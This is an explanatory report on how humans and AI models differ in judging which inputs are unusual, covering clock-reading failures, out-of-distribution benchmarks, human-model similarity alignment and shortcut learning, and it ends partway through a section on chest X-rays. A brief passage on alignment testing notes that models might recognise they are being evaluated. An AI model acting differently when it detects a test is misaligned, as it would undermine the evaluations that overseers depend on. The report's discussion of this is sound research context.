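# Mismatch between human and model judgments of what counts as unusual

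## What does it mean for an input to be unusual, and to whom?

The inputs an AI model receives, such as photographs or questions, can be unusual for people but not for the model, or the reverse. Some inputs that people see every day are rare in the model's training data, and some that people would find bizarre are routine for the model. This mismatch matters most to people who test AI systems, because they choose test cases largely by their own sense of what is unusual.

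An analogue clock is an ordinary sight for people, but models can find it hard to read. ClockBench is a set of 180 analogue clock faces that Alek Safar released in September 2025. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reports that people read 89.1% of them correctly and the best model read 13.3%. Later figures for the best model are 50.1%, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and 66.7%, from Illingworth for September 2026, so the gap has narrowed quickly but not closed.

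Some vision-language models misread clocks as showing 10:10. For *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, the BAAI FlagEval Team (2025) collected photographs of clocks and other instruments and deliberately left out clocks that stood at 10:10. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B still answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clock photographs. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so for 20%, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout never did. The team's likely explanation is that advertisers photograph clocks at 10:10 because it looks good, which would make that time far more common than any other in the models' training images. If so, a kitchen clock at 2:35 is a rare input for a model, even though people would find it ordinary.

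An input can therefore be unusual only to people, only to a model, to both, or to neither. In the table, "unusual to the model" means rare in its training data, the examples it learned from.

| | Ordinary to the model | Unusual to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary to people** | A watch advertisement with the hands at 10:10 | A kitchen clock at 2:35 |
| **Unusual to people** | A stack of household snapshots in which most clocks stand at 10:10 | A photograph so blurred that nobody can name the object in it |

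The evidence for the snapshots comes from image generators. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 of them for pictures of three identical clocks without specifying a time. In 67% of the pictures, all three clocks showed 10:10. Cazzaniga counted a clock as showing 10:10 if the hour hand was near the 10 and the minute hand was between 6 and 14 minutes past the hour, which is true of a running clock about 1% of the time. Cazzaniga measured only what the generators produced, so nobody rated the pictures for oddness, and the explanation that the 10:10 setting comes from advertising photographs is presumed.

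People's errors are evidence that the blurred photograph is unusual to them. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, analysed experiments in which people named the objects in distorted photographs. When the distortion was heaviest, people could only guess among the sixteen possible answers. Photographs this distorted are presumably also rare in models' training data.

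### Training, activations and distributions

A neural network is a very large formula, and training adjusts the numbers in it until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Models that handle pictures also learn from images. Post-training then uses a smaller, more selective set of material: sample conversations to imitate, ratings of the model's answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check.

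Both stages of training shape what is familiar to a model. The FlagEval Team further post-trained a smaller Qwen model on 3,900 synthetic pictures of instruments, with clock times spread evenly around the dial. The model's share of "10:10" answers on real clock photographs fell from 24% to 3%, but its accuracy across all the real instruments rose only from 14.6% to 19.7%. The new data reduced the habit of answering "10:10" more than it improved the model's ability to read instruments.

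While a network processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Patterns in the activations correspond to features, the properties of an input that the model detects and uses. Some features match a human concept such as "dog" or "French", but others match nothing that people have a word for.

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data in a stated reference set. The reference set is usually the training data, but it helps to specify which training data, because a raw page from a web forum may be typical of pretraining data and quite untypical of post-training data.

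A yes-or-no label also hides how far an input departs from the reference set, and in what direction. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks, and pictures the training data as an island:

- A fork from the training set, under lighting that the training pictures happened to omit, is still on the island. A new fork of similar design is near the shore.
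- A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table, is far out to sea.
- If the training forks had three or five tines, a fork with four is in a lake, with training data all round it and none at that spot.
- If the training forks had three to five tines, a fork with six is in a bay. Its material and shape are ordinary, and only the number of tines falls outside the range.

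People might hesitate over the six-tined fork as well. They would hardly notice the four-tined one.

### Three senses of "new to the model"

Even with the training data as the reference set, "new to the model" can mean three things.

*Rarity in the training data* is a property of the dataset. Someone with access to the dataset could measure it without running the model, for example by counting the clocks that show a time near 2:35.

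*Unusual processing* means that an input produces activations different from those that training examples usually produce. An observer finds this by recording the activations and comparing them.

*Internal unfamiliarity* also requires a signal inside the model that differs between known and unknown inputs and that the model's later computation can use. The nearest human counterpart is the feeling that a face is new.

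The kitchen clock is rare by count, but a model that answers "10:10" gives it the same response as a clock in an advertisement. This suggests, though an answer alone cannot prove it, that the model processes the two pictures in much the same way. Hu et al. (2026), in *State Beyond Appearance*, treat dial reading as a problem of representation as well as of missing data. They ask whether a model's features sort pictures by the instrument's physical state, and whether that order holds when the instrument's appearance changes. If the features sort by appearance instead, the model represents a clock at 2:35 much like the same clock at 10:10, and nothing inside the model marks the 2:35 reading as new.

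A model's processing can also be unusual without the model representing it as unfamiliar. For example, random noise might drive an image classifier's activations to values that no training photograph produced. An observer with a record of the training activations would notice, but a classifier with no feature that responds to such values would simply pick one of its labels, perhaps with high confidence. A model can also wrongly represent something new as familiar. An invented name that combines a common first name and a common surname may appear nowhere in the data, and a model may still represent it as the name of someone known.

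An input can also be rare and still be within a model's abilities. One of Cazzaniga's generators, MAI Image 2.5, drew every dial at the common time of 10:10, whether the request named no time, gave the times in digits, or described the position of each hand in words. When Cazzaniga attached a drawing of the dials, it got all nine pictures right, so it was able to draw the rarer times.

### Why people have no reference set

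The definition of OOD does not apply to people because, as Xu and colleagues point out, they have no finite, controlled training set, only a lifetime of varied experience. Nobody can list every clock a person has seen, or therefore determine whether a picture of a clock is OOD for that person.

Xu and colleagues use difficulty as a substitute. Their data covered 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, with four participants for each. For every combination they calculated a score:

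Δ = (mean logit accuracy on distorted pictures − mean logit accuracy on clean pictures) ÷ standard deviation of logit accuracy on clean pictures

The logit of an accuracy *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where raw percentages bunch up. Suppose people average a logit of 3 on clean photographs (about 95% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a logit of 1 on blurred ones (about 73% correct). Then Δ = (1 − 3) ÷ 0.5 = −4, meaning that blur lowers the average logit by four standard deviations. The actual scores fell into four groups, ranging from pictures that people recognize about as well as clean ones to pictures on which they do no better than chance.

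The score puts blur, noise and low contrast on one scale, which the raw settings of an image filter cannot do. But it measures difficulty, and a picture that people recognise instantly, such as an elephant in a swimming pool, can still strike them as very odd. That picture would count as unusual by ratings of oddness but not by error rates, which would pick out blurred pictures instead. Anyone who claims that something is "unusual to people" therefore has to state which measure they are using.

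### The ugly duckling and the grue emerald

Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, published in 1969 and named after the Hans Christian Andersen character, is an obstacle to a neutral standard of oddness, one that depends only on the objects. Such a standard would settle whether the people or the model had judged correctly. *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (Blumson, 2022) examines the theorem's consequences.

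Suppose there are three ducklings, A, B and C, and a cygnet, D, and that every possible group of them counts as a property, which an object has if it belongs to the group. Ducklings A and B share four properties, because a group that contains both can include or exclude each of the other two birds. The same is true of every other pair, including duckling A and the cygnet. With *n* objects, each pair shares 2 to the power *n* − 2 properties, a formula that Blumson quotes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If resemblance is the number of shared properties, the cygnet is no odder than any duckling.

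An odd one out appears only when some properties weigh more than others. Suppose the group {A, B, C}, "is a duckling", has a weight of 10 and every other group has a weight of 1. Any two ducklings then score 13, and any duckling paired with the cygnet, D, scores 4, so D is the odd one out. If the weight of 10 moves instead to {B, C, D}, which might be "is facing left", duckling A becomes the odd one out, even though the birds are the same.

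Philosophers have tried to avoid the conclusion by denying that every arbitrary grouping is a real property. Blumson argues that many otherwise attractive theories of this kind still make all pairs equally alike, and prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by naturalness or importance. This leaves open where the weights come from. A person's weights presumably come from evolution, upbringing and the task at hand, and a model's from its design and training, but the theorem does not imply that the two will differ. If the world makes some properties more natural than others, any good learner might weight those properties heavily, and people and models would mostly agree about what is odd. *Broadening the training set for alignment* cites John Wentworth's view that whether such "natural abstractions" exist is a crux in disputes over how hard it will be to make AI systems act as people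 intend.

Goodman posed a related puzzle about prediction, which Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, classed with the ugly duckling as one type of relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it with emeralds. An object is "grue" if it is examined before some future time *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations imply different colours for any emerald first examined after *t*.

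Whether a color word needs a date in its definition depends on which words are basic. English speakers need one to define "grue" as green before *t* and blue after, and "bleen" as the reverse, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need one to define "green". The date therefore doesn't explain why people project "green" and not "grue". Goodman argued that people project "green" because they and their predecessors have done so many times, while "grue" has no such record. He called this entrenchment, and it depends on the history of a practice.

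If the clocks in a collection of advertising photographs all show 10:10, the rules "report where the hands point" and "report 10:10" fit the photographs equally well. They give different answers for a kitchen clock showing any other time. People are used to reading the hands. A model that instead relies on the presence of a dial has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not when conditions change.

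### Consequences for testing

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as people intend, for instance whether it stays honest when a lie would finish the task sooner. Its designers usually want variety, and they create it by varying what people notice. They might write five hundred dilemmas set in hospitals, banks and ships, all in tidy prose and all ending with a choice between two options. A reader would find the collection varied, but if the model's features give more weight to format than to setting, the dilemmas are close to one dilemma repeated. Conversely, a reader would find a single request in fifty file layouts repetitive, while a model might process each layout differently. Adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model's response differ from a human's, are an extreme case of this mismatch.

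To a person, "2:35" and a description of where each hand points are very different instructions. In Cazzaniga's experiment, they had nearly the same effect across 20 current generators, which got all three clocks right in 34% of pictures when given digits and 30% when given the description. Adding the drawn dial to the description raised the figure to 75%. A tester who had tried only new wordings would have learned little about what these systems can do.

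*Broadening the training set for alignment* describes most evaluations as only slightly out of distribution, and the step from chatbot training to running the world as far out of distribution. The essay proposes that developers train on a wider range of decisions, such as whether to escape human control, and also vary details that ought to make no difference. But whoever chooses those details will tend to choose ones that people can see. If every scenario shares a feature that no tester has noticed, the model may even be able to tell that it is in a test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. People therefore cannot establish how varied a test set is for the model by reading it, however carefully.

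## How far do people and vision models disagree about which images are odd?

Researchers measure this disagreement mainly with two kinds of experiment. In one, people and models name the objects in damaged photographs, and researchers compare their mistakes. In the other, people and models pick which of three pictures is least like the other two.

### Mistakes on distorted photographs

A person and a model can each name 80% of a set of photographs correctly and still fail on different ones. Error consistency measures how far their failures coincide, beyond what chance would produce:

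error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a photograph when both name it correctly or both get it wrong. Suppose each is 80% accurate and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 64% of the photographs (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so their expected agreement is 68%. If they agree on 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If they never fail on the same photograph, they agree on only 60%, and their error consistency is −0.25.

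People make few errors on clean photographs, which leaves little to compare, so Xu and colleagues compared people with 31 models on distorted ones, using the 65 conditions and the difficulty score Δ described earlier. The score is a form of Glass's Δ, which divides by the standard deviation on clean photographs only, so a distortion doesn't look milder than it is when it affects some people far more than others. On clean photographs the mean logit was 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that reduced people to 50% correct, a logit of 0, would score (0 − 2.14) ÷ 0.28 ≈ −7.6. Guessing at random among the sixteen answers would give a score of about −17.

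Xu and colleagues found the four groups of scores by fitting bell curves, and named them, from easiest to hardest, reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. "OOD" here means far from people's performance on clean photographs, not from any model's training data. People's confusions were more alike within a difficulty group than within a distortion type, which is some evidence that the groups are more than a convenience. Cohen's *d*, a standardised difference, was −0.60 for difficulty and −0.16 for distortion type, where a negative value means more similarity within the group.

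The models came from three families. Convolutional networks process an image through small neighbouring patches, while vision transformers let every patch interact with every other. Vision-language models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learn from images paired with text. For each model, Xu and colleagues averaged error consistency with a stricter measure, misclassification agreement, which measures whether two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong label. They divided the result by the agreement between people. They left out the extreme group because people who are guessing have no shared pattern of errors for a model to match.

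In the near-OOD group, vision-language models and convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did. In the far-OOD group, vision-language models and vision transformers agreed with people about equally, and both did so more than convolutional networks. The error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and heavy noise, possibly because these networks rely more on texture than on shape. In both groups, people agreed with each other much more than any model agreed with them, although several models came close on misclassification agreement alone when the distortion was mild.

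Accuracy was a poor guide to these rankings. Vision transformers usually named more of the clean or lightly distorted photographs correctly than convolutional networks did, but of the three families, their errors were the least like people's in the near-OOD group. The two measures of agreement can also give different results. When contrast was very low, people largely agreed on which pictures were too faint to name but seldom gave the same wrong answer.

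The study used four participants per condition and sixteen object categories, so small differences between models deserve little weight. The models range from older classifiers such as VGG and ResNet to CLIP and BLIP. They include none of the large chat models of 2025 and 2026, so the persistent gap is a finding about earlier image recognisers.

### The odd one out of three

The odd-one-out task comes closer to measuring oddness than naming errors do, because naming errors measure difficulty. A person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The choice is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra.

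Nobody has to put the question to the network. Researchers record its activations for each picture, usually from one of the last layers, and compute the cosine similarity of each pair of lists **x** and **y**:

similarity = (**x** · **y**) ÷ (|**x**| |**y**|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The two pictures with the most similar lists count as the pair, and the third is the network's odd one out.

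Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used this method to compare the choices of dozens of networks with 1.46 million human choices, collected earlier from 5,301 people. The pictures showed 1,854 kinds of object from the THINGS collection. Guessing would match a third of the human choices. Because people disagree with one another, even a perfect predictor would match only about 67%, an estimate based on 1,000 triplets with 25 answers each. One vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, matched 37%. A much larger one trained on about three billion images matched 54%.

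Networks that were better at classifying ImageNet photographs agreed with people hardly any more than other networks did (the correlation was 0.10). The correlation rose to 0.70 when Muttenthaler and colleagues built triplets from the official categories of another image collection, so that the right answer depended on labels instead of human opinion. The task itself therefore did not cause the weak correlation. A network can evidently sort pictures into the correct categories while arranging those categories quite differently from people. A network's training data and training objective affected how well it matched human judgments, but its size and architecture made almost no difference.

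The researchers also fitted a linear transformation, which stretches and mixes the activations without changing the network, to make the similarities match human choices. On objects left out of the fitting, the best networks then matched 60% to 61.5% of human choices. Much of the information people use was therefore already in the activations but had too little weight, which is an example of the ugly duckling problem, where similarity depends on how features are weighted.

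Some of the remaining gap comes from triplets that people are unsure about. When people nearly all agreed, the networks trained on captioned images and the one trained on three billion images made almost no errors. Networks trained only on ImageNet got 10% to 30% of these easy triplets wrong.

### Retraining on human judgments

A transformation added after training leaves the network itself unchanged, and it can damage the fine distinctions the network has learned, for example between breeds of dog. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) presented, as a remedy, a transformation that also preserves each picture's nearest neighbours. The work drew on an enlarged set of 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. The review *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) reports that this method brought networks closer to people and improved their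 results on other vision tasks.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, went on to change the networks themselves. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the publication of this work in *Nature* in November 2025. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a transformation to one strong network, the teacher, so that it imitates the THINGS choices and also people's uncertainty about them. This raised the teacher's match with people from 44% to 62%.
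2. Sort ImageNet photographs into clusters by the teacher's new similarities.
3. Build ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and have the teacher judge them.
4. Train other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's judgments, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

The teacher's judgments are probabilities. If the three pairs in a triplet have similarities of 2, 1 and 0, the probability that the first pair belongs together is e² ÷ (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or about 67%, and the other pairs get 24% and 9%. The student learns to match all three probabilities, which show how close the choice is as well as which picture is odd.

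Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the result by collecting new choices from 473 people, with five people per triplet. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which networks chose the same picture as most people. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Pictures in the triplet | Before retraining | After retraining | One person against the rest |
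|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The disagreement was widest for pictures from three different categories, where people have to judge by something abstract, such as whether a thing is alive. One network originally placed lizards near some plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background, but after retraining it placed them near other animals. Some networks in the table have higher figures than people do, but this does not make them better at the task. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual differences, so a network that imitates the average person can match the vote more often than a real individual does.

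Retraining also brought the networks' uncertainty closer to people's. People take longer over triplets they find difficult. For pictures from three different categories, the original networks' uncertainty correlated weakly or not at all with those response times (−0.01 to 0.18). After retraining, the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51. The researchers also showed people triplets on which a retrained network and a comparison network gave different answers, and every participant chose the retrained network's answer more often. Evaluators can likewise select inputs to which two systems respond differently, known as controversial stimuli.

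Language training alone did not remove the gap. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose models that handle both text and images, did about as well as or slightly better than the better vision networks before retraining, but clearly worse than the retrained networks.

The human judgments were also useful in practice. With one labelled example per category, the students improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This suggests that some of the differences between how the models and people judged similarity were weaknesses in the models, not equally good alternatives. Models should not necessarily copy people in everything, however. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that similarity depends on context, that people and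 cultures may differ, and that human judgment has flaws.

### What should a benchmark count as unusual?

An OOD detector gives each input a score, and the system declines to answer if the score falls below a threshold. To test a detector, researchers need a list of inputs it should reject, and they disagree about what belongs on that list.

Researchers conventionally treat a test photograph as familiar if it comes from a category the classifier has learned, such as one of ImageNet's thousand, and as OOD otherwise. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, object that this rewards a detector for accepting photographs from familiar categories even when the classifier misidentifies them. It also leaves out familiar objects in an unfamiliar form, such as a blurred or cartoon dog. They propose that a detector should accept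 the images the classifier labels correctly and reject the rest.

Changing which images count as familiar can reverse the ranking of two detectors of out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The simplest detector scores each image by the classifier's highest class probability. Zhu and colleagues compared it with a newer method, GradNorm, by the share of OOD images each wrongly accepted when set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. The simple detector was 27.5% worse when every ImageNet test photograph counted as familiar, but 16.6% better when only the correctly classified ones did. In tests with 45 classifiers and eight datasets, it performed about as well as most of the newer methods or better. Zhu and colleagues conclude that researchers may have overestimated the field's progress.

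Their definition suits preventing errors but is less suitable for identifying unusual images. Under it, a bizarre photograph that the classifier names correctly should be kept, and a routine one that it gets wrong should be rejected. "Human-centric" is also a slightly generous description, because people supplied only the correct labels and nobody rated how odd the pictures looked.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reject the yes-or-no question of whether an image is out of distribution. They compare it to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. A benchmark may treat "African elephant" as familiar and "African bush elephant" as new, although few people would find the second new. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, measures degrees of semantic shift (changes in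 what a picture shows) and covariate shift (changes in its style or quality).

To separate semantic shift from covariate shift, they used a learned rotation to split CLIP's activations for each image into a content half and a style half. They learned the rotation from pairs of text descriptions that differed only in object or only in style, and it also works on images because CLIP represents text and images in the same space. An image's semantic shift is its distance from the nearest ImageNet training image in the content half, and its covariate shift is measured the same way in the style half. Dividing each shift into eight levels gives 64 possible groups of test images.

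Most detectors improved as the content became less familiar. Their AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random OOD image as more unusual than a random familiar one, rose by nearly 40% between the lowest and highest levels of semantic shift. GradNorm's AUROC changed much less, so this detector may respond to something other than content. On ordinary photographs, larger changes in style made most detectors slightly worse. On computer-generated pictures in extreme styles, such as papercut, several detectors improved as the style became stranger, which suggests that they were responding to the unfamiliar style.

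This explains why a single AUROC can mislead, because it depends on how many near-duplicates of familiar categories the test set contains. But a graded scale still depends on who or what does the grading. Long and colleagues use CLIP, so their levels measure how far something is from ImageNet according to CLIP, and both people and the classifier under test may disagree.

### When people would decline to answer

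Another possible standard is whether a person would refuse to name the object. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *VisAlign*, built a test of 900 pictures around ten familiar mammals, including zebras, tigers and humans. It has three groups:

- **Must-Act** pictures are photo-realistic and recognisable, even if the setting is strange, such as a zebra crossing a road.
- **Must-Abstain** pictures show something outside the ten classes, such as a truck, a donkey or a creature with an elephant's head and a zebra's body. Drawings and sculptures of the ten mammals also belong here.
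- **Uncertain** pictures are cropped or distorted to different degrees. For each one, 134 people either chose a mammal or answered that it was none of them, uncertain or unrecognisable.

The zebra on the road, like the elephant in the swimming pool, may look odd to people but is easy for them to name. The models had more trouble. Lee and colleagues scored them by Hellinger distance, which compares the model's probabilities *q* with the human proportions *p* over the ten mammals and abstention:

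distance = √(1 − Σ √(*pᵢqᵢ*))

The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. If 60% of people say "tiger" and 40% abstain, the distance is about 0.26 for a model that puts 90% on "tiger" and 10% on abstention, and 0.47 for a model that is certain of "tiger". For DenseNet, a convolutional network, with a basic abstention method, the average distance was 0.09 on ordinary photographs of the mammals and 0.26 on those with strange settings.

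None of the eight abstention methods that Lee and colleagues tried was good at both answering and abstaining. With DenseNet, a method based on adjusted class probabilities came within 0.08 of the human answers on ordinary photographs, but was 0.997 away on objects outside the ten classes because it almost never abstained. A method based on the distance to the nearest training pictures was better on those objects, at 0.61, but worse on the ordinary photographs, at 0.27. On the Uncertain pictures, every combination of model and method was between 0.54 and 0.77 from the human answers. The combination with the most correct decisions, 526 out of 900, still gave about 257 wrong answers where it should have named the right animal or abstained.

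These models were small and trained on about 1,100 photographs per mammal, so their results are little guide to what a current model would do. The human standard is also less natural than it seems. Only the Uncertain pictures have answers from a crowd, and a drawing of a zebra belongs in Must-Abstain because Lee and colleagues limited the task to photo-realistic animals. Without that rule, most people would call the drawing a zebra.

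## How does shortcut learning change what a model treats as familiar?

A training label gives the right answer but not the reason for it, so a network trained on photographs labelled "cow" can learn to rely on either the animal or the grass under its feet. The cue it uses determines which later photographs it treats as ordinary pictures of cows.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates shortcut learning with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that kept this pattern, but did no better than chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons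 were smaller. People would go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours that rule over the other two.

### How training selects a cue

Training repeats a short cycle many times:

1. The network labels a batch of examples, at first more or less at random.
2. A formula called the loss measures how far its answers are from the correct labels.
3. The training algorithm adjusts every number in the network slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss.
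4. Any cue that goes with the correct label therefore gains influence, and cues that are easy to detect tend to gain it first.
5. As the loss approaches zero, the adjustments shrink, so a harder cue that would give the same answers gains little.

Training does not check whether a cue is related to the label's meaning. Testing doesn't check this either, because developers usually test the model on data set aside from the same dataset, where the shortcut also works.

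Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and the background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of the training photographs. Many of the animals are small or half hidden, so the network can read their shape correctly only 90% of the time. If the two cues fail independently, and cows and camels are equally common, the best way to combine them is to add their log odds:

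- Background: ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2.944
- Shape: ln(0.90 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 2.197

When both cues point to "cow", the total is 5.141, which corresponds to a probability of 99.4%. When they conflict, the background wins by 0.747, a probability of 68%. The network's answer is therefore always the one the background suggests, and in training it is right 95% of the time. Now suppose that people use the network in places where the background matches the animal only 50% of the time:

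| Background | Shape | Share of photographs | Network's answer | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the animal | Read correctly | 45% | Right | 99.4% |
| Matches the animal | Misread | 5% | Right | 68% |
| Does not match | Read correctly | 45% | Wrong | 68% |
| Does not match | Misread | 5% | Wrong | 99.4% |

Accuracy falls to 50%, although using shape alone would have given 90%. In most of the photographs the network misclassifies, it detects the shape correctly but gives more weight to the background.

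Shortcut learning produces both kinds of mismatch. People easily recognize a cow on sand, but the network calls it a camel. Though an empty meadow contains no cow, the grass alone is enough for the network to answer "cow" with 95% confidence. Both pictures are new to the model in the sense that they are rare in its training data. But the network processes the cow on sand much like any other picture of sand, and its answer for the meadow gives no sign that the picture is new.

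Either better vision or more varied data could remove this shortcut, at least in principle. If the network could read shape correctly 98% of the time, shape would have log odds of 3.892, and the network would follow shape whenever it conflicted with the background. The network would also follow shape if the background matched the animal in only 80% of the training photographs, because the background's log odds would fall to 1.386.

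### Cows on beaches and cameras in new places

Three photographs in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) made the cow a standard illustration of shortcut learning. A commercial recognition service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". In the third photograph, also taken by the sea, it identified a "mammal" but not a cow.

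Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from camera traps, fixed cameras that animals trigger by passing, at 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten of the places and tested it on images taken on other days at the same ten and on images from nine others. It misidentified 19.06% of the animals at familiar places and 41.04% at new ones. With images cropped to the animal for both training and testing, the error rates were 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping removes most of the background, so the background probably accounts for some of the errors, but the rate still more than doubled at new places. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also changed from place to place, and the experiment did not separate their effects. The problem has persisted in classifiers built since 2018. *WildIng* (2026) uses the same collection, along with images from the African savanna,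 to test a model designed to cope with new regions.

Models also make the opposite error. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that captioned a green, hilly landscape with no animals as a "herd of grazing sheep". In *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, Madras and Zemel (2021) looked systematically for both errors in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Their "hard positives" show an object without its usual surroundings, and their "hard negatives" show the surroundings without the object. They trained a separate classifier for each of 171 kinds of object and background, and nearly all had a higher average loss on the hard pictures.

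The cow classifier put the probability of a cow at about 0.6% for a picture of cows standing on pavement, and at about 74% for a picture of a giraffe with some white cows on the grass behind it. The car classifier put the probability of a car at about 98% for a picture of a street with no cars. These probabilities are converted from the classifiers' losses. Madras and Zemel chose the street picture because two training methods differed most on it, so it is an extreme case. They chose the two cow pictures to contrast different definitions of an unusual context.

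### Texture, shape and the 2025 challenge

An object's own texture can also provide a shortcut. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and convolutional networks (CNNs) on pictures whose shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of sixteen categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network), and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks. ResNet-50's top answer for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 64%.

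Many ImageNet photographs can be labeled without using an object's overall shape. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five for 70% of them. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures labeled images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time when the two conflicted. It was also more accurate on most kinds of distorted images, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 60%, compared with 76% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs.

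Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the "texture" in these pictures included colour and pieces of outline, and that it covered the background as well as the object, which made the texture cue stronger. The response buttons showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape. A forced choice also shows only which cue a network follows when cues conflict, and the network may depend on a different cue in ordinary photographs.

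Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. Twenty people and a range of networks named the objects in 800 photographs. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each person's or network's accuracy on the intact photographs.

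| Cue weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50's performance fell far more when local shape was disrupted than when texture was suppressed. In a further test on ordinary photographs, networks did best when only shape remained and worse when only texture did. But by Burgert and colleagues' own measure, the smoothing left about half of the texture. A ResNet-50 had also classified most of the photographs with high confidence, which may have made the networks look more robust than they are.

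The 2018 measurements are still a valid record of how those networks answered when cues conflicted, but the claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture no longer stands. The cue the older networks relied on is better described as "local detail" than "texture", and their reliance on it depends heavily on training, as results from the repainted photographs had already suggested. People still recognise objects from scrambled pieces much more often than the older networks do. The cue that networks rely on also varies with the subject. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

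### Hospital markers on chest X-rays

People can see grass and elephant skin, so they can guess that a network is using them, but medical images contain cues that experts have learned to ignore. In 2020, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built similar networks to find out how they worked.

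Their first dataset, modeled on those in earlier studies, combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, gathered from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, even one irrelevant to medicine, therefore predicted the diagnosis. The networks did well on unseen X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Networks trained on a second dataset, with both groups of patients from one region of Spain, showed a similar drop when tested on X-rays from elsewhere.

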